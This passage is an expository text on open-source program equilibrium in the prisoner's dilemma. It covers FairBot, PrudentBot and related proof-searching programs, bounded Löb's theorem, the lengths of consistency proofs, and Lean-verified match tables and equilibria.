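A proof limit solves that problem, provided that it is part of the definition too. Let Rₙ(x) mean that a proof of at most n characters shows that x cooperates with every y for which Rₙ(y) has a proof of at most n characters. A program called ReasonBot(n) here can search all texts up to that length for a proof of Rₙ(opponent), cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. It always halts. When n is large, it also cooperates with its own copy:

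1. The statement "ReasonBot(n) cooperates with every y for which Rₙ(y) has a proof of at most n characters" restates the program's code, so it has a short proof.
2. Peano Arithmetic can check that proof line by line, which gives a somewhat longer proof of Rₙ(ReasonBot(n)).
3. For large n, this second proof is still within the limit, so each copy finds it and cooperates.

ReasonBot(n) can't be exploited if the proof system is sound. If it finds a proof of Rₙ(y), then y cooperates with every program for which such a proof exists, including ReasonBot(n). Like FairBot(k), ReasonBot(n) defects against its own contrary program. That program has to run ReasonBot(n)'s entire failed search before it moves, and no proof of at most n characters shows that the program is Reasonable.

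Two authors can now use different variable names, or add comments anywhere, and their programs will still cooperate as long as the proofs stay short enough. But they have to agree on the definition of Rₙ, including the proof system and the limit. The argument for two copies doesn't apply to programs with different limits, because each looks for a proof of a different property.

Whether a program is Reasonable also depends on how it would act in other matches. Suppose a programmer adds a line to ReasonBot(n) that makes it defect against CooperateBot, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The altered program still cooperates with ReasonBot(n), but ReasonBot(n) now defects against it, because a program that defects against CooperateBot is not Reasonable.

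## Cooperating when the opponent's cooperation can be proved

ReasonBot(n) defects against some programs that cooperate with it, because its test also covers how they would play against others. FairBot's test covers only the match at hand. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one:

FairBot(X) = C if the proof system proves "X(FairBot) = C".

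FairBot(k) checks every text of at most k characters for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The statement to be proved refers to FairBot's own source code, which the program can obtain by the recursion theorem. Without the length limit, the search may go on forever.

Vladimir Slepnev described a program of this kind in a 2010 forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*, but was not sure that the proof was right. The details are on a wiki page with the same title, under Slepnev's user name, Cousin it. The program searches for a proof that it and its opponent make the same move. Barasz and colleagues' version, which they named FairBot, searches instead for a proof that the opponent cooperates. A later post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, points out that the two conditions are equivalent if there is no proof limit.

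### The cooperators that FairBot(k) misses

FairBot(k) always halts, so by Rice's theorem, the programs it cooperates with cannot be exactly those that cooperate with it. It cooperates only with programs whose cooperation with it has a proof of at most k characters.

One cooperator that FairBot(k) defects against is its contrary program, which makes the opposite move to FairBot(k). If a proof of at most k characters showed that the contrary program cooperates, FairBot(k) would find the proof and cooperate. The contrary program would then defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. FairBot(k) does cooperate with CooperateBot, which makes the same move as the contrary program, if k is large enough.

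The record of the contrary program's run, which includes FairBot(k)'s whole failed search, is a longer proof that the program cooperates. A FairBot with a much higher limit could find that proof.

### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

If FairBot cooperates with X, it has found a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. If the proof system is sound, X does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable whatever its proof limit.

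If an opponent halts, a proof that it cooperates is reliable as long as the proof system extends Peano Arithmetic and is consistent. If the opponent defects, the record of its run is a proof that it defects, and a proof that it cooperates would contradict this. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, so FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

Unexploitability also limits an opponent's author to a payoff of at most 3. If FairBot cooperates, the opponent does too, and its author gets 3. If FairBot defects, the opponent's author gets at most 1. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

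Without a proof limit, FairBot no longer misses opponents that cooperate with it. If X outputs C against this unlimited FairBot, the record of X's run is a finite proof that X cooperates, and the search eventually finds it. If the rules count a program that never answers as having defected, the unlimited FairBot cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. Under the same rule, this is also true of Howard's copier, but two copiers never answer when they play each other, whereas two unlimited FairBots cooperate. However, the unlimited FairBot searches forever against DefectBot.

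### Why a match between two FairBots looks circular

When FairBot(k) plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members how this match would end. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 percent expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

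Critch and colleagues describe three lines of thought that mislead people here:

- One can try to work up from smaller limits, as in a repeated game. But FairBot(k)'s move depends on a search with limit k, and no program with a smaller limit takes part in the match.
- Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, which suggests that nothing settles the matter. But the programs are deterministic and always halt, so only one of these outcomes happens.
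- A proof of cooperation would seem to need a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on, which no finite text could contain.

A proof can reason about FairBot(k)'s search without carrying it out. FairBot(k) can't find a proof that only records its own run, because the record of a successful search contains the proof it found and all the texts tried before it, which makes the record longer than that proof.

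### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for the statement "φ has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Because proofs have code numbers, □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic, and Peano Arithmetic can prove things about it. Martin Löb published the following theorem in 1955:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

Since Peano Arithmetic is sound, the condition "if φ is provable, then φ is true" holds for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, Peano Arithmetic can prove this condition only when it can also prove φ. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", the condition means that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so Peano Arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

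For a match between FairBot without a limit and its own copy, let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. Peano Arithmetic proves □A → A. If A has a proof, FairBot's search reaches it, and FairBot then cooperates. This follows from reading FairBot's code.
2. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves A.
3. A proof of A therefore exists, so both copies find one and cooperate.

Step 1 doesn't assume that a proof of A exists. It says only what FairBot would do if there were one.

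### Two FairBots with different source code

The copies in this argument share one text, so a single statement covers both moves. Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two FairBots, F and G, that different people wrote. Let A be "F cooperates with G" and B be "G cooperates with F". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A, because F cooperates if it finds a proof that G does.
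2. □A → B, because G cooperates if it finds a proof that F does.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The argument uses F's text only in line 1 and G's only in line 2. Variable names, comments and even the programming language don't matter as long as Peano Arithmetic can prove both lines.

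Löb's theorem does not favour cooperation. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CupodBot(k), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, defect against each other when k is large. The proof is the same as the one for mutual cooperation, with C and D exchanged. The outcome depends on which move the programs make when their proof search succeeds. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas a proof that its opponent defects has no effect on its move.

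### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed by filling in blanks as in Peters and Szentes's contracts. Peano Arithmetic proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", written □L → φ. Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ.

1. If L is provable, then so is □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then so is □L, because checking a proof of L line by line amounts to a proof that L has one.
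3. Putting these together, if L is provable, so is φ. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. It also proves □φ → φ, and therefore □L → φ.
5. But that is equivalent to L, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved L.
6. Checking the proof of L gives a proof of □L, and with step 4 this gives φ.

This argument assumes some facts about Peano Arithmetic. Whenever Peano Arithmetic proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, and it can prove this fact about itself. It can also prove that whatever follows by ordinary logic from provable statements is provable. Logic textbooks prove these facts using the numerical coding of proofs. Two FairBots cooperate whether or not Peano Arithmetic is sound. Soundness is needed only to show that FairBot can't be exploited.

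Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works if the patient believes it will. A proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other is like that belief, because its existence is enough to make them cooperate. Critch and colleagues concede that L is hard to relate to what the programs do. They ask whether a more direct proof could refer to itself, roughly as "this is a proof of φ, so φ is provable, so φ is true".

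### When the proof fits within the limit

A FairBot with no limit on its proof search may never answer, so a usable version needs a limit, and the proof of cooperation has to fit within it. Slepnev's proof, in the post by Cousin it, followed the proof of Löb's theorem with a length limit at each step. When a reader asked why these limits should all stay below the program's own proof limit, Slepnev had only a rough argument. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* supplied a general bounded version of Löb's theorem.

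Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

If the proof system proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some number, then there is a threshold above which every p[k] has a proof of at most k characters.

Let p[k] be the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds such a proof and cooperates, so the condition holds for every k. Both copies therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

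The programs defect when k, the limit on proof length, is small. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and the statement that the opponent cooperates has to identify the programs. If k is 10, that statement alone is too long.

A larger k also makes the proof longer, because the programs' source code contains the number k. But writing k takes only about log k digits, so the limit grows much faster than the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof has 10,000 + 100 log₂ k characters. At k = 10,000 it has about 11,300 characters, which is over the limit. At k = 12,000 it has about 11,400, which is within the limit, and at k = 1,000,000 it still has only about 12,000.

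The real threshold depends on the proof system, how it writes numbers and programs, and the length of the two source codes. It also depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to prove that the proof exists. Critch and colleagues assume that the new length is proportional to the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. They show that this is enough, because the argument applies the polynomial only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k is far smaller than k once k is large enough.

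Duclaux and colleagues checked all this in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The part about proving that proofs exist takes up 96,000 of their 159,000 lines. They prove that a threshold exists but don't calculate it. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest k at which two short programs cooperate when using a weak proof system.

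The threshold matters only for results that need a search to succeed:

| Opponent | FairBot(k)'s move | Opponent's move | Holds for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | Every k | A sound system can't prove that DefectBot cooperates |
| CupodBot(k) | D | C | Every k | The moves are opposite and FairBot(k) is unexploitable |
| CooperateBot | C | C | Large k | The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is short |
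| Its own copy | C | C | Large k | The bounded version of Löb's theorem |

### A promise that a whole class of programs can keep

FairBot's part in the cooperation proof comes down to one promise: "If there is a short enough proof that you cooperate with me, I cooperate with you." Critch turned this into a criterion for programs of any design. Let A be a program with an adjustable number m, and let G be a fixed increasing function. A is *G-fair* if the proof system proves the following for every m and every opponent X:

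If a proof of at most m + G(length of X's text) characters shows that X cooperates with A, then A cooperates with X.

Under two conditions, Critch's theorem gives a threshold such that any two G-fair programs A and B cooperate when A's number m and B's number n both exceed it, even if m and n differ. Let e(ℓ) be the length a proof of ℓ characters can reach when the system writes it out in full and verifies it.

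- For proofs whose length is proportional to log k, e must grow more slowly than k.
- G(ℓ) must grow faster than e does for proofs whose length is proportional to ℓ.

If e is a polynomial of degree 16, for example, G(ℓ) = ℓ¹⁷ is enough.

The conditions make both programs' limits large enough for a proof that mentions both programs. When n is much larger than m, the length of the proof depends mainly on log n, the number of digits in n. B's limit is large enough because it is at least n. A's limit is large enough because B's text contains those digits, and G raises A's limit to match. Plain FairBot(k) doesn't raise its limit for longer opponents, so FairBot(1,000,000) can't cooperate with a FairBot whose limit takes more than a million digits to write out. A proof about that opponent would have to contain its text.

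An author can prove that a program is G-fair by reading its code, just as they can prove that CooperateBot always cooperates. FairBot with the larger limit searches for the proof and outputs C if it finds one, so it is G-fair. This claim can be proved even about an opponent that isn't predictable in general.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out G-fair programs, because they don't have to classify all other programs by behaviour. FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and doesn't test whether the opponent is G-fair. Critch's theorem guarantees that FairBot will find this proof if the opponent is G-fair.

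The definition of G-fair doesn't mention the class of G-fair programs either. This avoids the contradiction in property X, whose members have to cooperate with every member of X.

A G-fair program may also cooperate without finding a proof. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates. G-fair programs are guaranteed to cooperate with each other, but being G-fair doesn't protect a program against defectors. An author who wants both has to make the program cooperate only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, as FairBot does. CliqueBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove.

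FairBot cooperates when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, and defects when the opponent's code is too complex to analyse. Critch and colleagues conclude that a programmer who wants FairBot's cooperation should write simple code.

They also describe a more lenient program, CIMCIC(k), which searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, and cooperates only if it finds one. CIMCIC is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will then cooperate. For large k, it cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot(k).

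The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. A probabilistic FairBot can search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperate with probability q. If q is at least 1/2 and the limit is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q is 0.99.

### FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot

ε-grounded FairBot, which usually runs its opponent and copies the result, finds no proofs at all. Oesterheld proves that it and FairBot cooperate nonetheless. Let F be FairBot without a limit and E be ε-grounded FairBot. Let A be "E cooperates with F", whatever random bits E receives.

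1. □A → F cooperates with E, by F's code.
2. If F cooperates with E, then A. E either cooperates outright or runs F on E's text, gets C and copies it.
3. □A → A, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A, by Löb's theorem.

F then finds a proof of A and cooperates. The random bits add little difficulty, because the proof only has to consider two cases, one for each of E's instructions. It doesn't have to show that E halts against its own copy with probability 1, which would be harder.

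The match between E and CIMCIC is even simpler. Line 2, with CIMCIC in place of F, is the conditional statement that CIMCIC tries to prove. This statement follows directly from E's code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot form a program equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. Each author gets 3, and none of these programs lets an opponent's author get more. The authors therefore don't have to agree beforehand on whether their programs should simulate or search for proofs. CliqueBot, however, defects against all three, and they defect against it.

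### The cost of searching

FairBot's search takes exponential time if it tries texts in alphabetical order. In a comment on *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that a proof of cooperation might have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts, a number with about 3,000 digits. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could search for proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

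Critch and colleagues reply that the cooperation proof doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof first, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. More generally, a program can use any shortcut to look for proofs, as long as it runs the full search if the shortcut fails. Its opponent then only has to prove that the shortcut either leads to cooperation or leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, but left open how much the two programs' code could then differ.

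This reply works only for matches that end in cooperation. No proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot(k) has to try every text up to its limit before it defects. An author can safely add an exception for DefectBot's exact text, but not for every opponent that seems likely to defect, because an opponent's proof would then have to establish that the exception doesn't apply to it, which may be hard. ε-grounded FairBot doesn't avoid the long search either, because it has to wait for FairBot's search whenever it runs FairBot.

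### Different proof systems

The two programs may also use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that their FairBots still cooperate if the systems have enough in common. Suppose F searches for proofs in one system and G in another, and a third system, S, can prove that both systems prove everything S does. If □ now means "provable in S", then □(A and B) still implies that F and G both find the proofs they need. The rest of the argument works in S, provided Löb's theorem holds for S. Cousin it reaches a similar result by replacing "provable" with "provable in both systems".

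The two systems may even contradict each other. Suppose F uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and G uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. Both systems can prove everything that Peano Arithmetic can, which is enough for F and G to cooperate.

G's system isn't sound, though, so an opponent can exploit G if a program that never answers counts as defecting. The opponent can search for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and cooperate once it finds one. G's false axiom implies that the search will succeed, so G proves that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates too. But the search never ends, so the opponent counts as defecting and G's author gets 0. Opponents that always halt can't exploit G in this way, because its system is consistent despite the false axiom. An author should therefore decide whether to trust a proof system by its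 axioms, not by which opponents it leads to cooperation with.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

FairBot also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did. Against CooperateBot, it earns 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting. Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the result on behalf of Barasz and colleagues, considers this a serious fault. Anything that doesn't respond to a program's choices, such as a rock, can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and LaVictoire sees no reason to make concessions to a rock because it hasn't hurt anyone.

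FairBot cooperates with both CooperateBot and another FairBot, because a short proof shows that each cooperates with it. To treat the two differently, a program needs information about how they play against some other opponent. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues propose as an improvement, requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot as well as a proof that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.

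FairBot's leniency can also make a population of programs vulnerable to DefectBots. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, every program earns 3 in every match, so selection doesn't keep the share of CooperateBots down. As in the example with BLOCK, a DefectBot entering the population earns more than 3 on average once CooperateBots make up over two thirds of it.

Below that level, the FairBots protect the CooperateBots by making defection unprofitable. Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium for their library of eight programs, using payoffs each 1 lower than those here. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both authors choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. When an author chooses FairBot with that minimum probability, they choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and TitForTatBot with probability 2/9.

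## Claims that depend on a proof not being found

FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and anyone who sees that proof can check it. Confirming that FairBot defects is harder, because the opponent has to show that there was no such proof to find. FairBot's own proof system can't always show this, even when the opponent is DefectBot.

### FairBot against DefectBot

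Take FairBot without a proof limit, which searches the proofs of Peano Arithmetic. DefectBot never cooperates and Peano Arithmetic is sound, so the search never succeeds. If a program that never answers counts as defecting, the claim "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove it:

1. By FairBot's code, the claim means that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". Peano Arithmetic can verify this equivalence.
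2. If Peano Arithmetic proved the claim, it would therefore prove that at least one statement has no proof in Peano Arithmetic.
3. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would amount to a proof that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.
4. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

Barasz and colleagues use a stronger system, PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. In PA+1, there is a short proof that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. Like Peano Arithmetic, PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, but PA+2 adds that as an axiom, and so on.

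The same obstacle affects the claim that FairBot is unexploitable. Peano Arithmetic can prove that two FairBots cooperate, but it can't prove that FairBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, so it can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable. PA+1 can prove that no opponent that halts exploits FairBot.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot needs proofs of exactly this kind. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

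- Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The table shows how it plays, with the payoffs used so far.

| Opponent | Proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Proof that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | D | 4 |
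| DefectBot | No | Yes | D | 1 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | C | 3 |
| Its own copy | Yes | Yes | C | 3 |

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the condition about DefectBot holds because of the short proof in PA+1. Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that the condition holds. Each program then cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the other does, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do. A copy of PrudentBot also meets the condition, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

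If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that they defect against DefectBot, even though both do. A stronger system than PA+1 lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot cooperates with this FairBot only if it tests the condition about DefectBot in PA+2 or higher.

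In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, where CooperateBots make up a share s, a PrudentBot averages 3 + s, while the others get 3. Critch and colleagues point out that programs like PrudentBot could eliminate CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

Barasz and colleagues use a cold virus to make the same point about CooperateBot that LaVictoire made with the rock. People with a cold don't feel obliged to infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

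No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with a program exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

PrudentBot also misses some genuine cooperators. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. Each cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, so the extra condition never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating. But an opponent can't prove that WaitFairBot cooperates without proving that PA+K is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic is too weak to prove that. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore defect against WaitFairBot, and it defects against them.

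### AntiBot and the cost of certifying a failed search

A proof limit makes it provable that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. FairBot(k) tries finitely many texts, and a record of the whole search proves that none of them is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. A *certificate* is any proof that a search fails. Every failed search with a proof limit has a certificate, but it may be longer than the limit.

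Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot(k), which does the following when it plays its own copy:

1. Search for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy.
2. Cooperate if the search succeeds, and otherwise defect.

Suppose there were a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy. AntiBot(k) would find the proof and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So no such proof exists. The search therefore fails and AntiBot(k) defects, which makes the statement true. A certificate that the search failed would prove the statement with a few more lines, so the certificate can't be much shorter than k characters.

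AntiBot's search for a proof fails because AntiBot does the opposite of what the proof would show. An opponent can cause problems for FairBot without behaving this way.

### FairBot(k) against CupodTrollBot(k)

CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with every program except CupodBot(k), which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's text is CupodBot(k)'s, rather than comparing the texts directly. It defects if it finds such a proof and otherwise cooperates.

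When CupodTrollBot(k) plays FairBot(k), the statement it tries to prove is false, so its search fails and it cooperates, whatever k is. FairBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search with limit k fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot(k) defects and, with the payoffs used so far, its author gets 4 while CupodTrollBot(k)'s author gets 0.

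Nobody knows which of these happens for large k. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. If a contradiction had a proof slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any short statement, including "FairBot(k) is CupodBot(k)". CupodTrollBot(k) would find that proof and defect. So a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates also establishes Con(n) for an n slightly below k. FairBot(k) can therefore find such a proof within its limit only if the proof system can prove Con(n) in about n characters. FairBot without a limit faces the same obstacle, except that the question there is whether a consistency proof exists, rather than how long it is.

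The difficulty would disappear if CupodTrollBot(k) simply compared the two texts. A short proof would then show that they differ, and FairBot(k) would cooperate for large k.

### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that a proof of Con(n) in the system itself needs at least nᵃ characters for some positive number a, and asked whether a number of characters polynomial in n is always enough. As Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the lower bound comes from a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most n characters". Any proof of this sentence must be longer than n characters, but the sentence follows from Con(n) by a short argument, so Con(n) can't have a very short proof. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this bound. If a system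 proved Con(n) for all n at once, inserting a particular n would give a proof of that case with only about log n characters, fewer than the bound allows.

The answer to Friedman's question is yes for Peano Arithmetic and many other systems. A proof of at most n characters can contain only formulas of limited complexity. The system can define truth for those formulas and show that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line can't be a contradiction. The length of this argument in characters is polynomial in n.

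"About n characters" lies in the wide gap between the two bounds. Pudlák gives a sharper lower bound, n/log² n up to a constant factor, for proofs that may name an object once they have shown that it exists. For such proofs in finitely axiomatized systems that can encode sequences, Pudlák also gives an upper bound proportional to n. This upper bound doesn't cover Peano Arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. Even if it did, the shortest proof could still have 2n characters, which would be too long for FairBot(k).

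The question still appears to be open. Duclaux and colleagues knew of no answer in November 2026. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) treats polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) as known for systems with finitely many axioms, and studies when a system has such proofs of a stronger system's bounded consistency. Pudlák conjectures that if a system S is extended with an axiom stating that S is consistent, S has no polynomial-length proofs of the extended system's bounded consistency. That conjecture is also open.

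An author can avoid the question by choosing unequal limits. Because of the polynomial upper bound, a FairBot whose limit is a high enough power of k can prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, so it cooperates too.

PrudentBot faces the same problem when its proof searches have a limit. Critch and colleagues asked whether such a version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the limit k for both conditions. For large k it defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But to cooperate with FairBot(k), it must prove within k characters that FairBot(k) will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Whether it cooperates with FairBot(k) or with its own copy therefore depends on how long such proofs are. A higher limit can replace the stronger system here. If the test for defection against DefectBot allows proofs of up to a suitable power of k characters, both FairBot(k) and the copy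 pass it.

### FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k)

Duclaux and colleagues' proof that FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates relies on the two programs being each other's transposes, not on the length of any certificate.

Critch and colleagues conjectured this result but left it open. They saw that the tempting argument from symmetry was incomplete, because exchanging C and D in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats C and D alike, but they still had to deal with how arithmetic refers to programs. A sentence ordinarily identifies a program by its code number, and exchanging C and D in the sentence leaves that number unchanged, so the new sentence would still be about the original program instead of its transpose.

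The solution is to build the names of a program and its transpose from the same number, the smaller of their two code numbers. Each name also contains the symbols for C and D, and their order shows which of the two programs it refers to. Swapping the symbols then turns a program's name into the name of its transpose, as the argument requires.

The result also implies that any proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k) must be longer than k characters. CupodBot(k) cooperates because it finds no proof that FairBot(k) defects, although FairBot(k) does defect. If a proof of at most k characters showed that CupodBot(k) cooperates, FairBot(k) would find it and cooperate. So FairBot(k) can never verify that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it, even though this is true for every k.

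### A search that never fails

Some programs that cooperate only when a proof search fails never cooperate, because the search always succeeds. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate.

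Let p mean that DIMCID(k) defects in a given match, and q that its opponent does. DIMCID(k) searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q", and defects if it finds one. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with one short step, so if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID(k) defects and p is true. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that p has a proof when k is large. The argument doesn't use q, so DIMCID(k) defects whatever its opponent does. This also settles another of Critch and colleagues' open problems by showing that FairBot(k) and DIMCID(k) both defect when they play each other.

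### The Lean check

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID example shows, so Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to verify the result of every match. Lean checks proofs about whether the programs' searches succeed, because running the searches would take far too long. Twelve programs give 78 possible matches, including each program against a copy of itself. The Lean proofs settle 69 of these. For the other nine, they establish which outcome follows from each possible answer about proof length. The proofs add no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the proofs rely on has to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

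### The eight-program table

Duclaux and colleagues' main library contains eight of these programs, seven of which have already appeared. The eighth, EBot, defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or Howard's copying program, and defects if its opponent cooperates with neither.

Each cell shows the move that the program in the row makes against the program in the column, for large k.

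| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot(k) | CupodBot(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TitForTatBot | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| DBot | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| OBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| EBot | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot(k) | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
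| CupodBot(k) | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The moves marked with asterisks depend on the open question of whether FairBot(k) can prove, within k characters, that it defects against DefectBot. DBot and EBot both run FairBot(k) against DefectBot and cooperate because it defects, so FairBot(k) needs this proof to verify that they cooperate. The table assumes that FairBot(k) can't find it.

On Duclaux and colleagues' payoff scale, which is 1 lower throughout, mutual cooperation earns 2, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator 3 and cooperating with a defector −1. They let each author choose a program at random with fixed probabilities and computed 21 *extreme* equilibria, from which all the others can be obtained by mixing. The extreme equilibria fall into three groups:

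| Probability of mutual cooperation | Extreme equilibria | Programs the authors choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | FairBot(k), alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 11/18 | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| 0 | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

The table of moves explains why FairBot(k) has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Suppose that an author chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and FairBot(k) with probability f. The other author can get 2 by cooperating and must not be able to get more:

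- DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so 3c ≤ 2.
- OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot(k), so 2c + 3t ≤ 2.

The second inequality limits t to (2 − 2c)/3. Since f = 1 − c − t, this makes f at least (1 − c)/3. The first inequality limits c to 2/3, so f is at least 1/9.

### Populations and other libraries

All the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with this library ended in full cooperation, although full defection is also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot(k) all survived in 955 of the 1,000 populations. FairBot(k) survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15 percent.

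If FairBot(k) can prove within its limit that DBot and EBot cooperate, it cooperates with both. In that case, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Two more equilibria with partial cooperation appear.

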